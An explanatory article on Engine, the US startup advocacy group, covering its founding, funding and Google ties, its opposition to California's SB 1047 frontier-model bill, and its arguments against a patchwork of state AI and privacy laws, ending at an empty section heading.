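# Engine, the US startup advocacy group, and its arguments against AI regulation

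## What is Engine, and who pays for it?

Engine is a small American non-profit that lobbies, publishes research and files court papers on behalf of technology startups. It uses "startup" to mean a young company built to grow fast, usually with little revenue and often with outside investment. Engine began in San Francisco in September 2011 and now works from Washington, D.C., the only address on its website. Its executive director is Kate Tummarello. It takes positions on patents, immigration, tax, broadband, privacy and websites' liability for what their users post. In 2023 it made artificial intelligence a separate heading in its policy programme.

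Engine's case against many AI rules is mostly about cost. Large companies keep lawyers on staff, but a startup at the seed stage, the period after its first substantial outside investment, rarely can. Engine's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) puts the average seed-stage startup's total spending at $55,000 a month. At that rate, a company with $1 million in the bank would run out of money in about 18 months. Founders call this period the runway, and Engine contends that each new legal duty shortens it.

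Very few startups train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because training them costs so much. Many instead start from an open-source model, which here means one whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone may download and adapt. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular use, at a small part of the original cost. Engine worries that rules aimed at frontier developers will affect these smaller companies too. It wrote letters against SB 1047, California's frontier-model bill. In 2025 it wrote to Congress about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and more recently it filed a brief in the copyright litigation involving OpenAI.

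### Origins

Engine grew out of a fight over two anti-piracy bills that Congress was considering in late 2011, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. Both would have let the government and copyright owners seek court orders to cut foreign piracy sites off from payment companies and advertisers, and internet companies feared they would have to do the policing. Engine organised a protest letter from the founders of some of Silicon Valley's largest internet companies. Congress shelved both bills in January 2012, and Engine still treats their defeat as its founding moment.

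Accounts of Engine's founding year differ, probably because the group was active before its lobbying arm was legally formed. An older page of Engine's website gives 2011. In the 2023 report, Tummarello writes both that Engine launched twelve years earlier and that it was founded in 2012. The lobbying arm's tax return, reproduced on the non-profit finance website Siviq, lists 2012 as the year of legal formation. Engine already had a Twitter account and a web domain in September 2011, and about 300 entrepreneurs and investors came to its first meeting that December.

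At least two of Engine's three founders had worked at Google, but sources disagree about the third. The Intercept's *An Advocacy Group for Startups Is Funded by Google*, a news story from May 2018, names the founders as Luis Arbulu, Joshua To and Joshua Mendelsohn, and describes all three as former Google employees. The story reported on *The Lobbyist in the Garage*, a critical study by the Washington watchdog group Campaign for Accountability. That study counts only two former Google employees among the three founders. It names To and Mendelsohn as founders and also describes Mike McGeary, Engine's first political strategist, as a co-founder, so the two counts probably differ over who the third founder was.

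### Structure and people

Engine consists of two legal entities that share staff and several directors. Engine Advocacy is a 501(c)(4), a US tax category for non-profits that may lobby without a fixed limit. Engine Foundation, the research and education arm, is a 501(c)(3), a charity that the tax code restricts from lobbying freely. It was formerly called Engine Research Foundation. The foundation that files tax returns today has a different taxpayer number from the one that filed in 2013, and Cause IQ's *Engine Foundation*, a profile in a database of non-profits, dates its formation to 2017.

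The two bodies work closely together and share Tummarello's time. Pay records for 2024 show that Tummarello received $88,000 from Engine Advocacy for 16 hours a week and $132,000 from the foundation for 24. Tummarello, who was reporting on technology policy for The Hill in 2014, took over as executive director in 2020 from Evan Engstrom, a lawyer. Engstrom had succeeded Julie Samuels, who came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Samuels is now president of Engine Advocacy's five-member board, which also includes Mendelsohn, who is married to Samuels, and Derek Parham, another former Google employee. Engine had six staff in total at the end of 2023.

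Engine also lists thirteen people on its advisory board. Seven are venture capitalists or private investors, including Ron Conway, Brad Feld of Foundry Group and Hunter Walk of Homebrew.

Startups have no formal say in how Engine is run. Engine describes a network of "thousands of startups", most of which could not afford a lobbyist or trade association dues. But Engine Advocacy reported in its 2024 tax return that it has no members and that nobody outside the board elects directors. In its early years, a company could join by filling in a web form. The resulting list included Google, Facebook, Netflix and Uber. Engine later told The Intercept that the list was left over from an old version of its website. Startups cannot vote out Engine's leaders or withhold dues, so its claim to speak for them rests on how well it listens to them.

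### How Engine works

Engine does much of its listening through founder profiles. Since 2017 it has published a regular interview series, #StartupsEverywhere, in which founders describe their companies and the policies that have helped or hindered them. The series has more than 350 profiles and covers all fifty states. In 2023 it featured 33 companies and organisations in 19 states, including a maker of sweat-monitoring armbands in Cleveland and a laundry service in Lafayette, Louisiana. The profiles also help Engine recruit founders, who may later sign a letter, write a newspaper column with Engine's help or come to Washington.

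The annual "fly-in" of May 2023 is an example of how Engine combines these activities. In March Engine released a paper on what differing state privacy laws cost startups. In April more than 60 startups signed a letter asking Congress for a single federal privacy law. At the fly-in in May, eight founders from four states made the same request in Washington to their representatives and to committee staff. Each August Engine also runs Congressional Startup Day, when members of Congress meet founders in their own districts; the 2023 event included 18 meetings.

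Engine often writes its research with partners. Its *Research & Reports* page lists work with the Kauffman Foundation, which funds studies of entrepreneurship, and with the Charles Koch Institute. In January 2023, Engine and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology companies, published a paper on the free and cheap online tools that startups depend on. The association had an obvious interest in the conclusion, since its members sell many of those tools. The paper combined the association's own estimate of cost savings with a survey of startups in Engine's network.

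The rest of Engine's work is ordinary for a policy group. Its news page in late 2026 includes comments to the immigration service on visa fees, comments to the Federal Trade Commission on a proposed AI policy statement, and a letter to California legislators opposing AB 412, a bill on the disclosure of copyrighted training material. Engine also files amicus briefs, which are arguments that outsiders to a lawsuit submit to the court. In 2023, Engine and 18 people who earn a living online filed one in Gonzalez v. Google, a Supreme Court case on whether a platform is liable for what its algorithms recommend. Engine has also helped produce video games, including one in which the player acts as a content moderator.

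People easily confuse testimony with letters for the record. A witness appears before a committee by invitation and answers questions, while a letter is only printed alongside the hearing. In 2023 Engine helped several founders submit such letters, including to the House Financial Services Committee on who may legally invest in startups. Engine's *Sept. 11 markup of significant AI legislation* (2024) is also a letter, which Engine sent to the House Science Committee the day before the committee met to amend and vote on a group of AI bills.

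Engine's staff have testified on subjects other than AI. On 3 October 2017, Engstrom testified about online sex trafficking before a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee. The Intercept places this testimony in the Senate, but Campaign for Accountability cites the written statement, which carries the House subcommittee's name. The news page has letters, comments and briefs on AI but no testimony, though a member of staff may have testified on the subject in an earlier year.

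### The money

Engine is small by the standards of Washington lobbying. ProPublica's *Engine Advocacy*, a compilation of the lobbying arm's tax filings, shows revenue of $812,360 and expenses of $974,984 in 2024. Revenue was down from $1,376,233 in 2023 and at its lowest since 2016.

Most of the research arm's income is a grant from the lobbying arm. The foundation had revenue of $461,755 in 2024, according to Siviq, and Engine Advocacy reported giving it $374,468 for general support. Adding the two revenues would count that grant twice, so the table subtracts it from both revenue and expenses.

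| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine Advocacy, revenue | $1,376,233 | $812,360 |
| Engine Foundation, revenue | $618,664 | $461,755 |
| Grant from Engine Advocacy to the foundation | $458,792 | $374,468 |
| **Combined revenue without the grant** | **$1,536,105** | **$899,647** |
| Engine Advocacy, expenses | $1,226,594 | $974,984 |
| Engine Foundation, expenses | $555,853 | $453,162 |
| **Combined expenses without the grant** | **$1,323,655** | **$1,053,678** |

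The totals are approximate. The 2023 grant figure is Engine Advocacy's total for grants that year, assuming all of it went to the foundation, and it does not match an undated transfer of $485,556 listed by Cause IQ. The two bodies may also record the same payment in different years. Neither problem changes the overall result much. Engine's outside income fell by about two-fifths, from roughly $1.5 million in 2023 to roughly $0.9 million in 2024, and it covered the 2024 shortfall from savings.

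About four-fifths of the foundation's 2024 income came through the lobbying arm, whose public return withholds its donors' names, so readers of Engine's research can't see from that return who originally gave the money. A few gifts to the foundation are visible because grant-making non-profits must list what they give. Cause IQ records $120,000 from the Kauffman Foundation, for work on barriers facing founders from under-represented groups, and $10,000 from the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body.

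Engine describes its supporters as philanthropic organisations and technology companies, "many of which were startups themselves", and says it operates independently of them. The current donor list, from its 2025–2026 annual report, includes Amazon, Andreessen Horowitz, the Consumer Technology Association, Google, Meta, Stand Together and Workday, but does not include the amounts they gave. Andreessen Horowitz is the only venture capital firm on the list. Stand Together, a philanthropic network that the industrialist Charles Koch founded, has published an admiring profile of Engine, *Engine gives startups a voice in technology policy*. Amazon, Google and Meta develop large AI models, so they have a direct stake in the AI rules on which Engine lobbies.

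### The charge that Engine serves Google

Campaign for Accountability's May 2018 study argued that Engine was "little more than a creation" of Google, and that Google used the group to fight battles under a more sympathetic name. Rick Lane, a lobbyist who had worked for 21st Century Fox, had opposed both Google and Engine over the sex-trafficking bill. He told The Intercept that such a group would be worth paying for because far more lawmakers are moved by harm to startups than by harm to Google.

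The best part of the study is its evidence about Engine's founding. A November 2011 email described Derek Slater, a policy manager at Google, as starting "a new political advocacy org, Engine Advocacy", and asked guests at the launch party to reply to the Google email address of one of Slater's colleagues. Engine first shared an office with Hattery, a startup incubator that To and Mendelsohn had founded, and Hattery paid McGeary's salary. Google bought Hattery in 2013 and hired most of its staff. Engine replied that Slater had helped to get the group off the ground but was never a founder and never held a formal role, and that Google had never directly paid the salary of anyone at Engine. The admission that a Google policy manager helped to start the group is significant, because Engine presented itself to the press as a counterweight to companies like Google.

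Google and Engine had many later ties, some more significant than others. Both hired S-3 Group, a lobbying firm. Peter Pappas advised both on patents, and Marvin Ammori, a consultant who had called Google his largest client, sat on Engine's board. Google funded a 2013 paper on European technology jobs that Engine released, according to the paper itself. Campaign for Accountability also cited the order in which Google's staff followed Engine's Twitter account, but this shows only that they knew about Engine early. Lobbyists in Washington commonly have several clients, so shared consultants are better evidence that Google and Engine knew each other than that Google controlled Engine.

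Engine and Google both opposed SOPA and PIPA, and both wanted patent reform, more visas for skilled workers and more open radio spectrum. Both also fought the sex-trafficking bill, which narrowed the legal protection of websites against suits over users' posts. Google kept its own opposition to that bill quiet while one of its lobbyists cited Engstrom's statements to congressional staff. Google clearly found Engine useful, but a startup group with no Google funding might well have taken all of these positions, since a small website is less able than Google to survive a lawsuit over what its users post. Because startups and Google both stood to gain, the shared positions don't show which of them Engine was serving. Cases where their interests differ are more informative, and the two sides argued over a couple of them.

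Engine's favourite example is net neutrality, the rule that broadband providers must treat all traffic alike. In 2014 Engine called for regulating broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, the strictest option under consideration, while Google said little and the trade group it belonged to declined to endorse the idea. Campaign for Accountability had listed net neutrality among Google's priorities. Both descriptions can be true, because Google favoured the principle but said less about the means. The episode is some evidence that Engine would go further than its donor, but it doesn't show Engine opposing Google on something Google badly wanted.

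Antitrust is more awkward for Engine. Campaign for Accountability searched its website and social media and found nothing on Google's market dominance. Engine had opposed the merger of Comcast and Time Warner Cable and posted an item on the antitrust questions in Facebook's purchase of Instagram, but it said nothing when Google bought Waze and Nest. It has since written a good deal about acquisitions, defending them in 2022 and 2023 reports as a critical source of capital and talent for startups. That position suits Google, which buys startups, as well as founders who hope to sell and the venture investors on Engine's advisory board. It is least helpful to startups that want to stay independent and compete with Google. Engine's record on antitrust would look much the same whether it was deferring to a donor or speaking for founders and investors who hope for a sale.

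Engstrom told The Intercept that policy decisions followed the interests of startups in the network, "not the positions of our funders", and pointed out that those funders were a mixed group. Apple, Facebook, T-Mobile, Etsy and the Knight Foundation had all given money. So had Yelp, one of Google's fiercest critics, although a Yelp executive said the company had probably not paid anything in a while. Google called Engine an independent organisation it often agreed with, and noted that it disclosed its support on its own website.

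Google also noted that Campaign for Accountability did not disclose its corporate donors. The Intercept reported that one of its major funders was Oracle, then in a long lawsuit against Google over the Android operating system. Engstrom called the study an attempt to advance that dispute. An Oracle executive replied that the company had no part in the study and had never heard of Engine. The second claim is a little odd, because Campaign for Accountability itself lists a brief that Engine filed in Oracle's case against Google. Campaign for Accountability's funding is a reason to check its claims, but the main facts hold up. Engine and Google disputed what the ties meant, but did not dispute most of the ties themselves.

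Google has acknowledged giving Engine money every year from 2013, but neither Google nor Engine has published the amount. Campaign for Accountability counted $4.4 million in contributions to both arms of Engine between 2013 and 2015, or about $1.5 million a year. Engine Advocacy alone took in $3.8 million in those years and passed $1.8 million to the research arm, so the $4.4 million must exclude transfers between the two arms. Google's share of that total could have been a few per cent or more than half. Engine declined to give The Intercept exact figures.

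## Why did Engine oppose California's frontier-model bill?

SB 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to plan for, test for and guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Engine wrote to Wiener on 6 August to oppose the bill, and later that month it joined seven other groups in asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

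Engine argued mostly that the bill would hurt startups indirectly, by discouraging companies from building large models and sharing them. In its view, startups would then have fewer models to choose from and would pay more for them. Engine accepted Wiener's description of a "very small handful" of developers training the largest models, and did not claim that the bill would regulate many startups immediately.

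### What the bill required

The bill's supporters wanted to prevent what its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines as "critical harms". These include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also include mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity count too. The sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a group that organises young people around the harms of AI. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported in August 2024 that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, also backed the bill.

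The duties fell on anyone who trained a "covered model". A model qualified only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. The first test is a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a law applies. No publicly known model had reached this threshold when the law firm Orrick (2024) analysed the bill in July.

Before training such a model, developers had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and put safeguards in place. The bill banned release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers also had to hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

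Legislators amended the bill ten times. The 3 July text was current when Engine wrote its letter, according to LegiScan's list of versions, *Bill Texts*. Legislators amended the bill twice more before the coalition letter came out, the second time on 22 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains most of the changes.

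| | Text on 6 August | Text on 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million | The same |
| Fine-tuning a covered model | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at any cost | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million |
| Safety standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| Details of specific tests | Due before training | Due before release |
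| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Compliance statement | Under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division | To the Attorney General, with no new criminal liability |

### Would startups have fallen under the bill?

At the average seed-stage spending rate in Engine's own figures, a startup would need about 150 years to spend $100 million. But Engine called the bill's thresholds arbitrary and predicted that they would cover more firms as computing got cheaper and regulators revised the numbers.

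Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $100 million, or $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. Researchers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The example below uses hypothetical companies.

| Project | Operations | Cost | Text on 6 August | Text on 28 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open-source model of 70 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | $4,200 | Outside | Outside |
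| Train a new model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million | Outside | Outside |
| Train a new frontier model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $120 million | Inside | Inside |
| The same frontier model, with computing at a fifth of the price | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $24 million | Outside | Outside |
| Fine-tune a covered model very heavily | 4 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | Inside | Inside |
| The same heavy fine-tuning, with computing at a fifth of the price | 4 × 10²⁵ | $8 million | Inside | Outside |

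A startup might attempt projects like the first two, and neither comes close to the threshold. Real projects waste some computing power, but both would stay below the threshold even if they used ten times as much as estimated.

For new models, cheaper computing works against Engine's prediction. A model had to pass both the computing and cost tests, so if the price of computing fell to a fifth, a frontier model that once cost $120 million would drop out of scope. A developer would then need more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations to reach $100 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wanted a stronger bill, complained about this in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He argued that the law would weaken every year because the models outside it would keep getting more powerful.

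Regulators could not have extended the bill to those models. From 2027 they could have raised or lowered the compute threshold, but only a new law could have changed the $100 million cost threshold (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Even if regulators had cut the compute threshold to 10²⁴ operations, the bill would not have covered the startup with the $6.3 million model. Engine also warned that regulators might raise the compute threshold as the technology advanced and so affect more companies, but a higher threshold would have covered fewer models than the old one.

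Engine compared the thresholds to the federal income tax, which reached more people over time. The comparison is a fair warning about future legislatures, but it has little to do with the powers this bill gave regulators.

Engine's concern about fine-tuning, however, was valid when it wrote its letter. The July text set no dollar floor for fine-tuning a covered model, so as prices fell, smaller companies would have been able to afford the regulated amount. Regulators could also have lowered the fine-tuning threshold, and the Assembly committee had given them a reason to. It noted that OpenAI saw its models' behaviour begin to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, while leaked figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion. On that basis, a regulator might have set the threshold low enough to cover even the $4,200 project, if the startup had used a covered model as its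 base. Nine days after Engine's letter, Wiener announced a $10 million floor, which removed this danger and which no agency could change.

The signatories of the coalition letter raised a narrower problem. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) dates the letter to 27 August, and Chamber of Progress released it a day later in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). The bill measured cost by the average market price of cloud computing, but large customers negotiate private discounts, so the signatories doubted that anyone could work out the average. They were probably right about costs near the bill's threshold. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the price of 10²⁶ operations at $70 million, or $110 million on older rented chips, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The problem would have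 affected a company planning a $90 million training run, but not one spending $6 million.

The bill could still have imposed a few duties on small companies in other ways. For instance, a startup contracting for a covered developer would have had to follow the bill's whistleblower rules, and a company renting out very large computing clusters would have had to check its customers' identities.

### Judging safety before training

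In its letter, Engine first argued that a developer cannot certify that a model is safe before the model exists, so any such certificate would be "guesswork at best or disingenuous at worst".

This was a good objection to the bill as it stood in the spring. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) reported in April that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before training. By June the bill let a developer claim an exemption from most duties by certifying in advance that the model would have no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber called this a catch-22, since a developer has to train a model before testing it. The Assembly committee agreed that the provision was confusing and removed it seven weeks before Engine sent its letter.

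The requirement that remained on 6 August was the safety protocol. It had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to identify in advance the tests that would show this. Under the committee's text, reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. The developer had up to 30 days after release to submit the formal certificate of compliance, and by then would have had test results to rely on. Engine was therefore describing an earlier, stricter version of the bill, although it was still fair to ask how anyone could choose the right tests before training.

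Calvin conceded this, writing that testing can be iterative and that developers might not be able to specify tests at the start. The August amendments moved the deadline for recording specific tests to the model's release. A developer still had to write a protocol and describe a testing procedure before training, but no longer had to predict the result.

### Liability and the supply of open-source models

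Engine also objected that the bill penalised developers rather than the people who misuse models. It wanted legislators to regulate harmful outputs and high-risk applications, not the technology itself. The coalition letter made the same objection after the amendments, calling the failure to target misuse the bill's fundamental flaw.

Under the bill's final text, a developer whose violation caused harm could owe up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for a later one, plus damages. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, that is up to $10 million and then $30 million. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice replied that the bill held technology companies to the same standards as makers of nearly all other products, and that the companies found this frightening because it was new to them.

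The case for placing some duty on developers is strong when the harms are this large. Punishing a terrorist after a mass-casualty attack can't undo the deaths, and few attackers could pay for $500 million of damage. And only the developer can test a model before anyone else can use it.

The signatories of the coalition letter also misdescribed the amended standard. They wrote that developers would have to provide "reasonable care" that their models would not create harm, as if this were a guarantee. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and a developer could meet it by taking the precautions a sensible person would take, even if something later went wrong. The signatories also called the harms entirely theoretical because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties, but that is weak evidence about a bill aimed at models more powerful than any then available.

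Developer liability is a greater concern with open-source models. Engine argued that the bill would make companies less willing to publish these models, which spare startups most of the cost of training. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains why, using Meta's Llama models as an example. Meta trains Llama to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bombs, but anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it to remove those refusals, and Meta can't stop them. If Meta had to vouch for the altered copies too, its only safe option might be not to publish its models. Meta made a similar argument to legislators.

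Wiener's answers dealt with part of this. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported his assurances that developers would have to shut down only the models in their own possession, and would not be responsible once someone had turned an open model into what was effectively a different one. The second assurance was true only of fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million, far more than it costs to remove a model's refusals. In June, the Assembly committee had doubted whether an original developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much later modification.

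The August amendments helped further by making a developer liable only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled", and only if it had failed to take reasonable care. Read literally, the final definition of a derivative model also excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, perhaps by mistake. But the developer would still have had to test for the effects of later modifications, and a court could still have found that the original model materially enabled harm from a modified copy. A cautious lawyer at Meta would have had reason to hesitate before releasing the company's largest models.

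Some supporters thought the bill should work this way. They saw no reason to let a company release a model if it couldn't do so without an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The disagreement is about how dangerous the largest open models would become, which Engine's letter did not address.

The loss to startups would also have been limited. Companies could still have published any model that cost less than $100 million to train without taking on any duties, and falling training prices would have made those models better each year. The bill didn't cover any of the open models that startups were using in August 2024. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that foreign open-source models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Chinese developers took the lead even though the bill failed,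 so their lead must have had other causes.

### Leaving California and protecting incumbents

Engine warned that developers might leave California or stop building models. Encina Advisors' *Economic Analysis* (2024), hosted on the California Chamber of Commerce's website, argued that other states would attract developers because those states already had clusters of AI companies and moving there would cost less than moving overseas. It also noted that 32 of the 50 companies on a Forbes list of the most promising private AI companies were in California, and that those 32 had raised 91 per cent of the group's funding.

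Leaving California might not have freed a company from the bill, though. The final text defined a developer by the model it trained, without mentioning where the training happened, and the law firm Foley & Lardner read the July version as covering companies that either train or provide covered models in California. A company that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers might therefore still have been covered. Wiener pointed out that people had also predicted an exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law, and that it hadn't happened. A privacy law is an imperfect comparison, but Engine offered no example of its own.

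The letter also mentioned "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect established companies because newcomers struggle to afford them. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Assembly committee that the bill would entrench the largest developers. This argument has some merit for a company trying to join them. Audits and safety staff cost roughly the same whatever the size of the model, so a hypothetical $2 million in compliance costs would add 2 per cent to a $100 million training run but only 0.2 per cent to a $1 billion one. Engine did not estimate the actual cost.

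But a newcomer that can spend $100 million on one training run is much larger than the startups in Engine's runway argument. The bill would have imposed no costs on smaller companies, only on their larger rivals. Google and Meta, which have both given Engine money, wrote to oppose the bill. Their opposition makes the moat argument less plausible but doesn't refute it, because large companies sometimes oppose rules that would hurt their rivals even more.

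Engine liked one part of the bill, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups called CalCompute. Engine agreed that the cost of computing was one of the main barriers to developing AI, and it asked legislators to pursue the idea through a separate bill, SB 893. By late August, SB 1047 only set up a group to design CalCompute, subject to future funding. The coalition letter criticized the bill for reducing the project to a feasibility study. Engine ended its own letter by arguing for national rules over a patchwork of state ones.

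### The veto and the laws that followed

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amended version 30 to 9 the next day, according to the legislation-tracking website FastDemocracy. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

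Like Newsom, Engine wanted rules for high-risk uses, as its letter said. But Engine feared that the bill would come to affect smaller developers, while Newsom complained that it ignored smaller models. Google, Meta, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and eight members of California's congressional delegation had also opposed the bill, so Engine can't claim much credit for the veto.

Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). In September 2025, he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a full safety framework.

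New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047. The version legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced the spending threshold with the $500 million revenue test.

A revenue test protects startups more directly than SB 1047 did, because a company with little income avoids the heaviest duties even if investors give it $200 million for a training run. But SB 53's lighter duties have no minimum dollar threshold. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, and they will have to publish and report too. Engine's prediction about thresholds therefore fits SB 53 better than it fitted SB 1047, although the duties that would reach smaller companies are much milder.

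## Do differing state AI laws hurt startups, and what does Engine want instead?

Engine ended its SB 1047 letter by asking for national rules instead of a "patchwork" of differing state laws. Its argument again rests on fixed costs. Reading a new law and changing a product to comply costs a small company about as much as a large one, and a startup has to pay again if a second state passes a different law. A $15,000 legal bill is more than a quarter of what the average seed-stage startup spends in a month, but it is negligible for a company that spends $55 million a month.

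Startups that sell online face this problem early because they often have customers in many states soon after launch. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) calls inconsistency a bigger problem than any single rule and warns that a company with users in a dozen states could face a dozen sets of duties. Engine's March 2026 commentary *Digesting Trump’s AI wishlist for Congress* argues that differing rules also affect where startups hire and how they grow.

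### The privacy study

Engine's main evidence comes from privacy law. *Privacy Patchwork Problem*, the paper it released before its 2023 fly-in, appears to rest on interviews. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *State Data Privacy Laws*, a University of Michigan student worked with Engine from September 2022 to February 2023, asking people at startups what state privacy laws cost them and whether the laws made it harder to grow.

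Engine previewed the results for a House subcommittee in *Startups need a federal privacy framework that works for them* (2023). Individual startups had spent $100,000 to more than $300,000 on privacy infrastructure and compliance. Each additional state cost them $15,000 to more than $60,000. Engine compared these sums with its figure of $55,000 a month for a seed-stage startup.

| | Cost | Months of seed-stage spending |
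|---|---|---|
| One more state's privacy law | $15,000 to $60,000 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| All privacy work so far | $100,000 to $300,000 | 1.8 to 5.5 |

Based on Engine's figures, one more state law would shorten the 18-month runway of a startup with $1 million in the bank by between eight days and just over a month. A total cost of $300,000 would leave the company with less than 13 months.

It is hard to know how typical these figures are. Neither the preview nor the Ford School's description gives the number of startups interviewed, though the preview quotes seven founders. Engine reported ranges without an average, so most startups could be near the $15,000 end. Founders who had spent heavily on privacy were probably more willing to talk about it.

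Engine has also described the cost per state in different ways. In the preview, it is what startups spend on each added state. In a later update on state legislation, Engine wrote that startups "expect" to pay $10,000 to more than $60,000. By 2025, Engine was describing the figure as the cost each time a state adds or amends a law. Expected costs are weaker evidence than actual spending, and a cost per change could recur in the same state, since states may amend their laws many times.

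Startups would still spend some of the larger total under any privacy law, or under none. One founder in the preview runs a company that works with children and calls protecting their data the priority. Only spending on duplicate work counts against the patchwork. Engine's *New research shows state privacy patchwork costs startups hundreds of thousands* says that much of the spending goes on such work, which does nothing for users' privacy, but gives no percentage.

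The state privacy laws passed since Engine previewed its study provide a rough check on its figures. Five states had comprehensive laws at the time. By January 2026 there were 20, according to Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce. At Engine's rate, the 15 new laws would have cost a startup operating nationwide between $225,000 and $900,000, or four to 16 months of seed-stage spending. Few seed-stage companies could have paid the higher sum and stayed in business, so the new laws must have cost most of them much less than that.

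One likely reason is that most of the 20 laws follow Virginia's model, so a company can reuse much of its work. Crenshaw makes this point while arguing for a federal law, and names California and Maryland as stricter exceptions. He puts the cost of California's latest rules to small businesses at more than $10,000 a year.

Another reason is that some laws exempt small companies. California's privacy law applies only to businesses that have more than $25 million in annual revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make at least half their revenue from selling personal data. A seed-stage startup seldom has $25 million in revenue, but a popular free app could reach 100,000 people quickly. Engine complained in 2019 that California's exemption left out many startups.

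### Do the figures carry over to AI?

Engine reports that legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026. Most bills never become law, so this number is a better measure of how much legislation startups have to track than of how much they have to comply with. Engine also notes that in 2026 legislators shifted from broad laws covering every industry toward narrower rules on particular products and uses. A startup that predicts crop yields, for example, has to find out about a law on chatbots but can then ignore it.

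Startups that make companion chatbots or similar products, however, do face a patchwork of state laws. Tech Policy Press (2026) counted 14 states that passed laws on these products in 2026. Republicans fully controlled the government in eight of those states and Democrats in the other six. California and New York had already passed companion-chatbot laws in 2025.

State laws on automated decisions overlap, so a company can reuse much of its compliance work across states. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, lists their common requirements: telling people when AI plays a part in an important decision, letting them opt out or contest the result, offering human review, and managing the risk of error and bias. A startup that ranks job applicants, for example, could write one notice and set up one appeals process for all of these states.

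The startup would still have to work out where the laws apply to it. Some cover a tool only if it is a "substantial factor" in the decision, while Colorado's covers one that plays more than a trivial part. The startup could avoid the question by following Colorado's rule everywhere, but then Colorado would in effect be setting its national policy. Engine is right to count the extra work startups face when a law changes. Colorado replaced its original AI Act in 2026, so a company that had prepared for the first version would have had to redo some of its preparation.

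The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group that wants to keep state protections for children, concluded in April that state AI law is not the "dire" patchwork the Trump administration describes. That seems right for most startups, but less so for companies that make chatbots or hiring software.

Engine has no direct estimate of what state AI laws cost. In a 2025 letter to Congress, it cited two estimates of the cost of the European Union's AI Act. The first, from an EU-funded study, was well over $200,000 at the start and nearly $80,000 a year afterwards. The second, from a think tank, was almost half a million dollars at the start. Both estimates date from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act. They are also a poor guide to costs for most American startups, because the Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit.

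The best-known national estimate of a patchwork's cost is again about privacy. ITIF's *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion More* (2022) estimated that 50 state laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years in out-of-state compliance, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. ITIF, a technology think tank, favours a federal law that overrides the states, and it assumed that every state would pass a law. None of these figures measures what a state AI law costs an American startup.

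### The 2025 moratorium

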